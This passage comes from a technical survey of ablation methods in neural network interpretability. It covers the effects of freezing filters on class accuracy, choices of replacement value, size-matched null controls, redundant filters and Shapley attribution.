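These 20 filters also matter to classes other than ski resorts. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, but misclassifying every ski resort image would have lowered it by at most 0.27, so most of the loss came from other classes. This is consistent with the filters detecting snow, mountains, houses and trees, which appear in many kinds of scene. Across the layer, filters that ranked among the top four for many classes matched visual concepts better than filters that were important to only one class or none.

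Bau and colleagues found further support in adversarial attacks. They altered 1,000 images to make the network give a chosen wrong label and recorded which filters' activations changed most. These tended to be the filters they had already identified as important to the original class or the wrong one. When an attack made the network label a ski resort as a bedroom, for example, the activations of the snow and mountain filters fell and those of the bed and sofa filters rose.

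### Training networks to be less selective

By 2020, the results on selectivity were mixed. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites one study that reproduced the original finding and another, by Amjad and colleagues, that reproduced it for single units but found signs that selectivity was beneficial when many units were removed together. Leavitt and Morcos attributed some of the disagreement to the use of ablation. Removing a unit from a trained network doesn't show whether the network needed to learn selective units.

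They therefore changed the training. Networks normally learn by minimising a loss that measures their errors. Leavitt and Morcos added a term for the average selectivity of the filters, $\overline{SI}$:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. In an 18-layer ResNet trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, setting $\alpha = -1$ lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Even when selectivity fell to 0.12, the network was as accurate as one trained normally. In a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, penalising selectivity could reduce it by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2% in accuracy. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network, to about 25% in the most extreme case on Tiny ImageNet.

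A network could avoid the penalty by spreading its selectivity over combinations of filters, so that no single filter looked selective. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combinations of filters with the highest selectivity. In most layers this maximum fell too, so training had suppressed selectivity there and not just spread it out. In the last two convolutional layers, the maximum stayed about the same no matter how strong the penalty was, so those layers could still separate the classes just as well by using filters in combination.

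This is good evidence that networks don't need highly selective filters to classify images well, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. Another network might recognise bedrooms without anything like the bed filter, but this AlexNet got many more of them wrong when its bed filter was frozen.

Ablation measures only the effect of removing a neuron from a network that was trained with it. Leavitt and Morcos list this as a limitation, but that effect is exactly what one needs to measure to find out what a particular network's predictions depend on.

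How training spreads information across filters affects the results of freezing. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with dropout in the last convolutional layer, which randomly turned off half of that layer's filters at each training step. Freezing any one of those filters then lowered accuracy on its worst-hit class much less, though filters in the previous layer became more important. Batch normalization also reduced the largest drops in class accuracy, but that comparison is less certain because zeroing a filter's weights may leave a constant output in a normalized network. The obvious next experiment would be to freeze filters in the low-selectivity networks and measure whether accuracy on individual classes still drops.

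### Classes that improve

Freezing a filter can also raise accuracy on some classes. In the small MNIST network described earlier, Meyes and colleagues found that removing unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. Removing unit 19 lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly because the network got worse at recognizing the digit 1. Removing unit 12 did the most damage, lowering accuracy on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 by more than 80 points each.

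Freezing a unit can raise accuracy on one class because classes compete for the same images. Suppose a handwritten 5 gets a logit of 4 for "3" and 3.5 for "5", so the network misreads it as a 3. If freezing a unit lowers only the logit for "3", by 1, the network gets the image right. Accuracy on 5s goes up, though the network may now misread many real 3s. Meyes and colleagues suggest that training produces a similar trade-off, in which the network misreads a few digits so that it can get many more right.

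For this reason, a gain in a class's accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the network has become better at recognising that class. A network that labelled every image "5" would score 100% on 5s. Balanced accuracy accounts for this by also counting the other digits that the network wrongly labels "5".

Meyes and colleagues found similar gains in VGG-19. For each filter in a layer, they disabled that filter and those with the most similar weights, up to 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% of the layer. The network got worse at recognizing most classes but better at recognizing some, especially when the groups were small and the layer mattered little overall. The same layer could matter much more to one class than to another. For one ImageNet class, disabling 10% of the filters did far more damage than average in two of the layers and less than average in a third.

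These results fit the idea that classes depend on different filters, but they are weaker evidence than the bed filter result. Each test disabled a group of filters, and 25% of a 512-filter layer is 128 filters. This version of VGG-19 also used batch normalization, so constants left by the zeroed filters may have caused some of the losses and some of the gains.

### Emotion-selective filters

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for filters selective for emotion in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, which had never learned to classify emotion. They showed the network greyscale photographs from two collections used in psychology, which people had rated from unpleasant to pleasant. They compared each filter's average responses to pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures, taking into account how much the responses varied. They called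 a filter selective for an emotion only if it preferred that emotion in both collections.

To test whether the filters selective for an emotion mattered, the researchers replaced the network's final layer with one that had two outputs, such as "unpleasant" and "not unpleasant", and trained only that layer. Then, in one convolutional layer, they froze either all the filters selective for the emotion or the same number of random filters.

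The F1 score measures performance here. It runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unpleasant pictures that the network identifies with the share of its "unpleasant" labels that are correct. The table gives the result for whichever layer showed the largest fall in F1.

| Picture collection | Emotion | F1 score, intact | F1 score, selective filters frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | Pleasant | 0.70 | 0.56 |
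| IAPS | Neutral | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| IAPS | Unpleasant | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| NAPS | Pleasant | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| NAPS | Neutral | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| NAPS | Unpleasant | 0.67 | 0.41 |

Freezing random filters made almost no difference. Amplifying the selective filters instead of freezing them raised the scores slightly, at best from 0.62 to 0.69. Liu and colleagues found similar results in AlexNet.

The comparison with random filters supports the view that selectivity predicts which task a filter matters to, but the table overstates the effect in a typical layer because it reports the largest fall among 13 layers. The F1 score may also exaggerate what the network lost. Filters that are more active for unpleasant pictures will tend to raise the "unpleasant" output, so freezing them all may only make the network use that label less often. Its F1 score would then fall sharply even if its outputs still ranked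 unpleasant pictures above the rest. Random filters would push the output in both directions, so their effects would largely cancel out. Measuring how well the outputs rank the pictures would show whether this is what happened.

The experiment shows that a new final layer, trained to judge emotion, came to depend on these filters, but not whether the original network used them to recognise objects.

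### Experiments from 2026

The clearest recent case of damage to a single class comes from research on unlearning, which tries to make a trained network forget something without retraining it. In *UnAct*, Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) worked on the last block of an 18-layer ResNet, whose 512 channels feed the classifier directly. They found the channels most active on images of one class, weakened their incoming and outgoing weights, and repeated this for up to 20 rounds. They chose channels by activation alone, but the most active ones were strongly class-selective.

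On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the target class fell from 93.3% to 0%, averaged over five target classes, while accuracy on the other nine classes rose slightly, from 95.2% to 95.6%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 0% on the target class and from 77.3% to 76.6% on the others. Overall accuracy can hide the complete loss of a class, since it drops by about 9 points on CIFAR-10 but only about 1.6 points on CIFAR-100.

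Muizz and colleagues showed that weakening selective channels near the output can stop a network from predicting one class while barely affecting the other classes. Their method weakens many channels at once instead of freezing them, so it doesn't measure what any one channel contributes. The network also still contained information about the "forgotten" class. When they trained a simple classifier on the features just before the output, it could pick out that class almost perfectly. Setting the class's logit to zero worked about as well as their method.

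Other kinds of network show similar effects:

- *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that suppressing the 10% of units most selective for faces impaired recognition of faces but not of other categories.
- *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) describes an audio network in which 26 neurons responded specifically to classical music and jazz. Ablating them hurt classification more than ablating random neurons did, but recognition of country and pop improved.

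Single components can have much weaker effects. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied features rather than filters. A second network had extracted these features from an image model's activations. Suppressing one of them lowered the logit of the correct class by 0.098 on average, compared with almost nothing for a random feature. But this never changed the predicted class, even on the 50 images that activated each feature most.

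Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, offer another reason why an informative filter can look unimportant, which is that other channels in its layer may carry the same information. They froze 2,720 channels one at a time in three kinds of convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100. For each channel, they measured how closely its activity tracked the margin of the correct class and how well other channels in the same layer could reproduce its activity. These two properties were almost unrelated, so a channel can carry a lot of information about the answer and still be easy to do without.

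When freezing a channel did noticeable damage, Safaai and colleagues tried replacing its activity with an estimate based on eight other channels. This helped in 84% of cases and typically undid about two thirds of the damage. But their measures of replaceability only weakly predicted the damage from freezing, with rank correlations below 0.2. They measured the loss over all classes together, so they may have missed channels that only one class depended on. Nobody has yet checked whether the filters that do the most damage to a single class when frozen are the ones that other filters can't replace.

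## Replacement values and damage caused by disturbance alone

Most of the experiments described so far froze filters at zero. Another value would have done a different amount of damage. Some of the damage may also have had little to do with what the filters computed, because freezing a filter can change a prediction either by removing useful information or by pushing the network's activations away from their usual values.

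### Four replacement values

As before, $c_k$ is the grid that takes the place of the feature map $a_k(x)$. With a set of reference images $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the four common choices are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{zero:}\quad & c_k = 0 \\
\text{mean:}\quad & c_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n a_k(x_n) \\
\text{resample:}\quad & c_k = a_k(x'), \text{ with } x' \text{ a random reference image} \\
\text{optimal:}\quad & c_k = \arg\min_{c}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_n L\bigl(p(x_n \mid do(a_k = c)),\; p(x_n)\bigr)
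\end{aligned}$$

In the last line, $p$ is the network's class probabilities, and $L$ measures how far the frozen network's probabilities are from the intact network's. Li and Janson (2024) introduced the optimal value in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They search for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean, because there is no direct formula for it.

None of the four replacements depends on the image being classified, so they all remove everything the map contained about that image. They differ in what they keep:

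- Zero keeps nothing.
- The mean keeps whatever is the same across the reference images, such as the filter's usual level of activity. If researchers average each position separately, it also keeps the usual layout, such as more activity near the top of the picture, where there is often sky.
- Resampling keeps a realistic map, with normal peaks and gaps, but one that belongs to another image.
- The optimal value keeps whichever constant disturbs the output least on average.

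Replacing a unit's output with its mean differs from replacing it with zero only by a constant. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) uses this to delete units efficiently, absorbing their means into the next layer's biases, as with the leftover constants discussed earlier.

The choice of reference images matters too. If they are all bedrooms, a bed filter will have a high mean, and freezing it there will keep most of the evidence for a bed. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across the reference inputs. In their example, a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, one connection carried only the positions of the input symbols, which were the same every time. Resampling left that information intact, so the connection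 looked unnecessary, although zeroing would have destroyed it and made the connection look essential. Both results are correct, but only zeroing tests whether the model needs information that stays the same across inputs.

### Is zero arbitrary?

People who study language models often object that zero is an arbitrary value. Whether that is true of a filter depends on its activations.

The table shows how much each replacement changes the activations of two invented filters, assuming that the resampled image is unrelated to the original. The first filter is sparse. It outputs 10 at 5% of positions and 0 everywhere else, so its mean is 0.5 and its most common value is 0. The second filter is always near 10, with an output of 9 at half of the positions and 11 at the other half.

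| Replacement | Sparse filter: average change | Sparse filter: average squared change | Steady filter: average change | Steady filter: average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 101 |
| Mean | 0.95 | 4.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Resample | 0.95 | 9.5 | 1 | 2 |

Zero is a poor replacement value for the steady filter. The filter always outputs about 10, and the later layers learned their weights with that value present. Freezing the filter at zero therefore mostly measures the effect of removing that constant.

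The sparse filter normally outputs zero where its pattern is absent, so freezing it at zero leaves 95% of positions unchanged. Freezing it at its mean of 0.5 changes every position to a value the filter never produces. If the next layer has a 3×3 slice of weights for this filter, all equal to 0.1, freezing at the mean adds 0.45 to the sum at most positions of an image that doesn't contain the pattern. Freezing at zero wouldn't change the sums for that image.

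Replacing a unit's activation with its mean gives the smallest average squared change of any constant, so the mean is the best constant if the network's loss grows with the square of the change, equally steeply for every image. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves a more careful version of this result. One of its conditions is that the gradients of the loss with respect to the unit's activation cancel out over the data. But a ReLU can block a small change completely or pass it on in full, so squared change is only a rough guide to damage.

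Morcos and colleagues tested both values on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, using cumulative ablation curves like those described earlier. Freezing at zero did significantly less damage than freezing at the mean. They had calculated the mean separately for each position in the map, so a failure to preserve the usual layout can't explain why the mean did more damage.

Sparse filters would explain this result, but Morcos and colleagues don't report how sparse theirs were. The result is still slightly surprising, because replacing a filter's output with its mean preserves the average of the next layer's sums, while replacing it with zero shifts that average. Preserving the average should suit a network whose batch normalization relies on stored averages. In these networks, the shift apparently did less harm than adding a constant to every map. The test froze many filters cumulatively,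 so the comparison might differ for a single filter.

Pruning researchers had mostly used zero as well. However, *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) argued that replacing a unit's output with its mean should change the loss less than replacing it with zero, because a unit with a constant output, like the steady filter, is useless even if the constant is large.

The usual advice for language models is to avoid replacing activations with zero. Miller and colleagues call the mean and resampling "more principled" because they keep the model closer to its normal activations. This advice is sensible for transformers, where most components add their output directly to a running total without a ReLU, so zero doesn't usually mean that something is absent. It doesn't necessarily apply to filters that output zero at most positions.

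Even in language models, the choice between zero and the mean matters mainly when the mean is far from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy lost when units were frozen at each value. In five models with mean activations very close to zero, the two sets of losses correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose means are often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541. Anyone planning to freeze filters can check in advance whether the means are near zero by plotting each filter's activations.

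### Activations that never occurred in training

A more serious objection is that any replacement may produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training. The later layers were trained only on activations from real images, so their response to anything else may reveal little about how the network normally works.

Choosing a common value for the frozen filter doesn't prevent this, because the combination with other filters' values may be new. Suppose one filter outputs 2 on bright patches and 0 on dark ones, and another does the reverse. Their activations, $a$ and $b$, always add up to 2. A filter in the next layer computes $\max(0,\, 2 - a - b)$, so it outputs 0 on every training image. If someone freezes $a$ at zero, this filter outputs 2 on every bright patch. Zero is a common value for $a$, but without freezing, $a$ and $b$ are never both zero. The filter may then push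 the prediction in any direction, because its outgoing weights never affected the prediction on a training image. Freezing $a$ at its mean of 1 also activates the filter on bright patches, but with an output of 1 instead of 2.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that replacement values taken from real images can still put a network in a state it doesn't naturally reach. In the paper's simplest case, the natural states for a class fill a disc of radius 1 in a plane. One image lies 1 unit to the right of the centre and another lies 1 unit above it. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the first with the vertical coordinate of the second gives a point about 1.41 units from the centre, outside the disc. With enough such swaps, some point will land outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes. Resampling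 one feature map from another image while keeping the others is a swap of this kind.

Unnatural states aren't always a problem. Grant and colleagues call a change harmless if later layers remove its effect, as when a ReLU turns both the old and the new value into zero. They call it pernicious if it activates hidden pathways, like the silent filter above. Such a pathway can produce the result the experimenter expected, but for the wrong reason. Whether a change is harmful also depends on the claim being tested, because a change that doesn't affect the output may still invalidate a conclusion about an intermediate layer.

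Telling the two apart is hard because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, a real network has no ground truth, and nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) shows how badly zero can mislead as a replacement value. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each one. Some of these networks also have a few register tokens, which don't belong to any patch and store information about the whole image. The researchers replaced the registers in every layer after the first, then measured how well a simple classifier trained on the network's output could label ImageNet photographs.

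| Registers replaced with | Accuracy, DINOv2 with registers | Accuracy, DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact) | 67.3% | 62.0% |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 25.4% |
| Their means | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| Random noise with the same mean and variance | 67.0% | 62.0% |
| Registers from other images | 67.8% | 62.0% |

DINOv3 needed something like normal registers, but not the ones for the particular image. The other three replacements removed the image-specific content as thoroughly as zeroing did, and accuracy hardly changed. Zeroing alone would have suggested that the network depends heavily on what its registers contain.

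A control supports this reading. When Parodi and colleagues replaced a different token, the one that summarises the image for classification, with its mean, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as with zeros. Replacing a token with its mean can therefore do severe damage. Registers behave like the steady filter in the earlier example. A convolutional network could have filters like that too, especially where batch normalization gives them a large positive offset.

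### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson start by asking how well a model could have done without the component. They divide the damage from a replacement into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input. Spoofing is the harm from inserting a misleading value, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or put the model into an incoherent state.

All replacements that are independent of the input delete the same information, so any difference in the damage they do must come from spoofing. The replacement that does the least damage therefore gives the best measure of deletion's effect.

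They also prove that no other replacement of this kind does less damage than the optimal constant. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can do less damage than the best constant. Resampling uses a random value, so its expected damage is an average of the damage done by each possible value, which can't be lower than the minimum.

Their main comparison used GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". They ablated each attention head and each of the other main blocks in turn. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. By their argument, about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation, the least damaging of those three methods, was spoofing.

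They compared these rankings with those from a more careful replacement, which gave each component its value from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resampling ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation. This is good evidence, but it comes from one task in one language model.

The argument is convincing if the aim is to measure the loss of information about the input. But under this argument, losing a useful constant counts as spoofing. If the steady filter's value of 10 keeps the next layer working, someone might reasonably say that the network depends on the filter for that constant. Optimal ablation excludes this dependence by design.

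Even when the question is about a single prediction, the search for a constant must use many images. With only one image, the search could choose the filter's actual map for that image, and freezing the filter there would do no damage. Using images of only one class causes a milder version of the same problem. It would be safer to choose the constant on a varied set of images and test it on others.

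Second, the definition doesn't require the optimal constant to be neutral, or even a value that the component ever takes. In the bright-and-dark example, freezing $a$ at 2 keeps the silent filter silent everywhere, so the search might return 2, even though that value normally indicates a bright patch. Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, because every possible value may convey something.

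### Whether conclusions survive a different value

A simple precaution is to repeat the experiment with another replacement value. The same components often turn out to matter most, but the amount of damage changes, and the results of sufficiency tests can change completely.

*Beyond Importance* (2026) tested 24 groups of components in GPT-2 on recalling facts. The same group ranked first whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a value from another input. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, zeroed sets of components in five language models and reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiments with means. But in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the score for ranking attention heads by ablating them one at a time ranged from 0.603 with zeros to 0.753 with means, so the choice of replacement can change rankings.

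*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) froze random neurons in the attention layers of a vision transformer at zero, their mean or their most common value, which the paper calls the peak. With half of these neurons frozen, accuracy fell from 80.3% to between 47.7% and 48.7% for all three values, and the differences were well within the error. Resampling lowered it to 39.3%, but the replacement activations came from random pixels, which are hardly a natural source. Most neurons in attention layers have activations spread fairly evenly around zero, so their mean and peak are also near zero, whereas the sparse filter has a peak of 0 and a mean of 0.5.

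Sufficiency tests vary more with the choice of replacement value because they replace almost everything. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), removing a set of components from a transformer gave results within seven percentage points of each other across three replacement values. When only that set was kept, the prediction survived in 33% of cases if everything else was set to zero and in 3% if it was resampled. Zeroing also removed components that opposed the prediction, so the target's logit could end up higher than in the intact model.

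Miller and colleagues found similar instability in a well-known set of GPT-2 components for the task with John and Mary. Its discoverers reported that the set recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name, but other reasonable choices of what to replace, and with what, gave results above 100% or below 0%.

Bau and colleagues also ran a sufficiency test, keeping 20 filters for "ski resort" and zeroing the other 492. Their result may well hold up, because zero is a more natural value after a ReLU than in a transformer. But zeroing the other filters also removed evidence for rival scenes, so the test would be worth repeating with resampled maps.

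### Size-matched nulls

Changing the replacement value doesn't show whether the network depended on what the filter computed or was just easily disrupted at that point. Even the best constant changes the next layer's sums, and very small changes may be enough to disrupt some parts of a network.

Comparisons with random filters help only partly, because they usually match the number of filters but not the amount of activation removed. If the chosen filters are more active than the random ones, freezing them disturbs the network more. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) deals with this in a language model by adding random features to the control set until removing the set changes the activations about as much as removing the features of interest.

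*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) goes further and reuses the ablation's own numbers. MambaVision is an image classifier with two convolutional stages followed by two stages that combine Mamba blocks and attention blocks. Mamba blocks process the image patches in sequence and update a running summary, while attention blocks let each patch use information from the others directly. Each block adds its output to a running total, as in a ResNet.

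For mean ablation, Kousar and Zia replaced a block's output $x$ with its average $\bar{x}$ over 256 reference images. This adds $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$ to the running total. Their main control, the shuffled null, adds the same numbers but assigns them to the wrong channels. If $\Delta$ is (2, 0, −1) at some position, the null might add (−1, 2, 0). Both changes have the same size and enter at the same place, but the shuffled one no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

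They kept each shuffle fixed for all images and positions, and averaged the results over ten shuffles. They call the difference in damage the content effect:

$$C = 100 \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \bigl(\text{correct}_{\text{null}}(x_n) - \text{correct}_{\text{real}}(x_n)\bigr)$$

Each term is 1 if the network classifies the image correctly and 0 if it doesn't. If accuracy is 80% under the null and 78% under the real ablation, $C$ is 2 percentage points. A value near zero means that a meaningless change of the same size did about as much damage.

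They tested three sizes of MambaVision on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In the smallest, MambaVision-T, ablating one of the 12 blocks lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 points. The shuffled nulls did almost the same damage, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two. Averaged over the blocks, the content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. They had decided before the main runs to treat any effect within 0.10 points of zero as equivalent to no effect.

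Ablating one block lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, more than ablating any other, so an ordinary analysis would call it the most important block in the network. But the shuffled nulls at the same position lowered accuracy by 1.29 points. The block ranked high because of the size of the change and the fragility of that position, and there was no sign that its particular content mattered to accuracy when the other blocks were intact.

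To check whether the method can detect content, Kousar and Zia also ran it on two transformers without Mamba blocks, DeiT-Small and Swin-T, and found clear effects in both.

| Network | Average damage per block | Blocks where the real ablation was significantly worse | Blocks where the null was significantly worse | Largest positive content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 points | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0.19 points |
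| Swin-T | 1.66 points | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 1.0 points |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 points | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 4.2 points |

The narrow interval for MambaVision is less conclusive than it looks, because positive and negative effects cancel in an average. Swin-T's average content effect was only +0.07 points, even though most of its blocks had significant effects. Removing MambaVision's blocks also did little damage, which left little room for a large content effect. Kousar and Zia therefore divided the typical size of the content effects by the typical damage, after correcting for noise, and got 0.20 for MambaVision-T, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. Relative to damage, MambaVision's content effects were similar to Swin-T's. The safest conclusion is that removing one of MambaVision's blocks does little harm, and that any change of the same size would cause most of that harm.

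The shuffled null isn't perfectly neutral either. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, it caused a drop of 10.1 points, while the real ablation caused a drop of only 1.4. Shuffling can put a large change into a channel that normally carries small values, which may be worse than losing the original content. As a check, Kousar and Zia kept every number in its own channel and randomly flipped the signs. In MambaVision-T, this gave almost the same average content effect, −0.005 points. Ablation with outputs from other images also ranked the blocks almost exactly as mean ablation did. It did somewhat more damage, as they expected, because replacing one sample with another typically makes a change about $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as replacing it with the mean. The sparse filter shows the same ratio, since its average squared change doubles from 4.75 to 9.5.

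Using too few shuffles can give the wrong answer. The first block of Swin-T had a content effect of +1.65 points with one shuffle and +0.32 with ten. The result also depends on the reference images. When the researchers enlarged the input images, they found an average content effect of +0.23 points with recalculated means, but none with the means from the smaller images.

MambaVision's predictions may still depend on what its blocks compute. Kousar and Zia also removed all the blocks of one type together. In MambaVision-T, removing all six attention blocks lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. Across both block types and all three network sizes, removing a whole group lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the corresponding sum.

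Shuffled nulls applied to a whole group of blocks did much less damage than the real changes. Using a different shuffle for each block could make this comparison unfair, because real changes from neighbouring blocks may point the same way and add up, while shuffled ones would not. So the researchers also used one shuffle for all the blocks in a stage, which preserves this alignment. For the six attention blocks, this raised the damage from the null from 4.2 to 7.8 points, still far below the 20.6 points from the real changes. Groups of blocks therefore carry content that the network needs, although removing any one block barely shows this. The evidence was weaker for pairs of neighbouring blocks, because the aligned nulls reproduced nearly all of the extra damage in three of the four strongest pairs.

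### A control for one feature map

Kousar and Zia ablated whole blocks, which write to hundreds of channels at once, and did not ablate the network's convolutional stages. Their results don't measure how much of the damage from freezing a filter comes from disturbance alone. The control below is inferred from their method, and they did not test it.

A single feature map has only one channel, so a control can't shuffle channels within it. Shuffling the positions of the change instead fails in some networks. A ResNet averages each map of its last convolutional layer before classifying, and shuffling positions doesn't alter that average, so the control would have exactly the same effect as the real ablation. Subtracting the frozen filter's activations from another filter's map could make that map negative, which is impossible after a ReLU.

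It works better to shuffle the change one step later, in the next layer's sums. Freezing filter $k$ at $c_k$ changes the sum for filter $m$ by

$$\delta_m = w'_{m,k} * \bigl(c_k - a_k(x)\bigr)$$

The control applies the same changes but shuffles them among the filters, so filter $m$ receives $\delta_{\pi(m)}$, where $\pi$ is a random permutation. If freezing changes three sums by −1, 0 and 0.5, the control might change them by 0.5, −1 and 0. The overall size of the change is the same, and the sums can be negative because they come before the ReLU. If the next layer has batch normalization, the changes should be shuffled after normalization, since a change of 0.5 before it may be large for one map and tiny for another.

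Suppose freezing a filter cuts the lead of "cat" over the next-highest class in one prediction from 4 to 2.5, a loss of 1.5. If 200 shuffled versions cut the lead by 0.3 on average, and only two cut it by 1.5 or more, then about 1.2 of the loss depends on where the filter's output goes, which is good evidence that the prediction used the filter. If the shuffled versions instead cut the lead by 1.4 on average, almost any change of that size would have done similar damage, so the loss is little evidence that the prediction used this filter in particular.

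When the replacement value is zero, the sign-flip check doubles the filter's activations, because freezing subtracts the whole map and flipping the sign of that change adds the map again. If the filter supports "cat", doubling it should usually raise the cat's lead. If the lead falls whether the filter is removed or doubled, disturbance is a likely cause, although doubling may also push the activations beyond their normal range.

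In a network with shortcuts, the shuffle works directly only for filters inside a block. For a filter at the end of a block, changing the sums in one layer would miss the effect that travels along the shortcut. The control is unnecessary for the final feature maps of a ResNet, because their averages go straight into a weighted sum for each class, with no further layers to disturb. Freezing one of these maps changes each logit by that class's weight for the map times the change in the map's average, whether or not the new value is natural.

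Elsewhere the main drawback is computing time. With 200 shuffles for each of the 512 filters in VGG-16's last convolutional layer, one image would need 102,400 extra runs, though each run would involve only the fully connected layers that follow.

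## Redundant and interacting filters

Freezing a filter that the network uses may change nothing if another filter can do the same job, so the lack of change doesn't prove that the filter is unused.

Suppose filters A, B and C each have an activation of 1 on a photograph of a cat. A filter in the next layer computes $h = \max(0,\, 1 - a - b)$, and the lead of "cat" over "dog" is

$$\text{lead} = 2c - 1 - 2h$$

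In the intact network, $h$ is 0 and the lead is 1. Freezing A alone at zero leaves $h$ at 0, because $b$ still equals 1, so the lead stays at 1. Freezing B alone has the same effect. Freezing A and B together raises $h$ to 1 and lowers the lead to −1, which changes the label to "dog". Freezing C alone also lowers the lead to −1. The network therefore predicts "cat" only if C and at least one of A and B are unfrozen.

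Measuring the lead instead of the label often reveals small effects, but here freezing A alone doesn't change the lead either. Gradients don't help, because a slight change in $a$ leaves $h$ at 0. A filter D with the same activations as A but no outgoing weights also has zero gradient and no effect when frozen. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component on all these measures. Freezing B first distinguishes A from D, because freezing A then lowers the lead by 2, while freezing D still has no effect.

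The interaction between two filters is the damage from freezing both, minus the damage from freezing each alone:

$$I_{AB} = D_{AB} - D_A - D_B$$

For A and B, the interaction is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2. A positive interaction means that each filter can compensate for the loss of the other. If a prediction depends on both filters, losing the second adds little to the effect of losing the first, so the interaction is negative.

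Interactions can be large in real image classifiers. Removing all six attention blocks from MambaVision, for example, did about seven times as much damage as the six separate removals added together. Testing every pair of filters takes a lot of computation, because a layer of 512 filters has 130,816 pairs, and these tests would still miss a function shared by three filters.

### Removing units one after another

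Cumulative ablation, which removes units one by one without restoring them, takes less computation. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, chose it because removing a single unit often had a negligible effect. They used fully connected networks, not convolutional ones, and averaged each result over 35 or 50 networks trained from different starting points.

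They ranked units mainly by mutual information, which measures how much knowing a unit's output helps in predicting the class. They then removed units from the top or the bottom of the ranking. Two layers of their CIFAR-10 network gave very different results:

- The third hidden layer had 250 units, of which about 70 were active. Removing those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify, and removing all the others had almost no effect.
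- The fourth hidden layer had 500 units. Destroying classification took the removal of about 250 top-ranked units, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy.

Most of the third layer was idle, while the fourth layer had a lot of spare capacity. Freezing units one at a time could easily have made both layers look full of useless units.

The ranking worked only within a layer. When Amjad and colleagues ranked the whole network at once, removing the least informative units did more damage than removing random ones. Those units were mostly in the first layer, where each unit carries little information about the class but detects general features that later layers depend on. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. It supports the suspicion that pooling layers distorted the correlation between selectivity and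 damage that Morcos and colleagues reported. But the pattern within layers was less clear in networks with batch normalization, so it may not hold in many modern convolutional networks.

Ranking units by their individual information also overlooks interactions. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two on/off units where the class depends on whether exactly one of them is on. Neither unit alone carries any information about the class, but together they determine it. Conversely, two identical units both rank high, although the network would work with only one of them.

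The order of removal also affects which unit appears responsible for a change in the label. In the cat example, if A, B and C are removed in that order, the label changes when B is removed, but if B is removed first, it changes when A is removed. Neither order is more correct, so one solution is to average the results over all orders.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed this average in 1953 as a fair way to divide the reward of a game among its players. For the cat example, start with all three filters frozen and restore them one at a time:

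| Order of restoring | Filter that brings back "cat" |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
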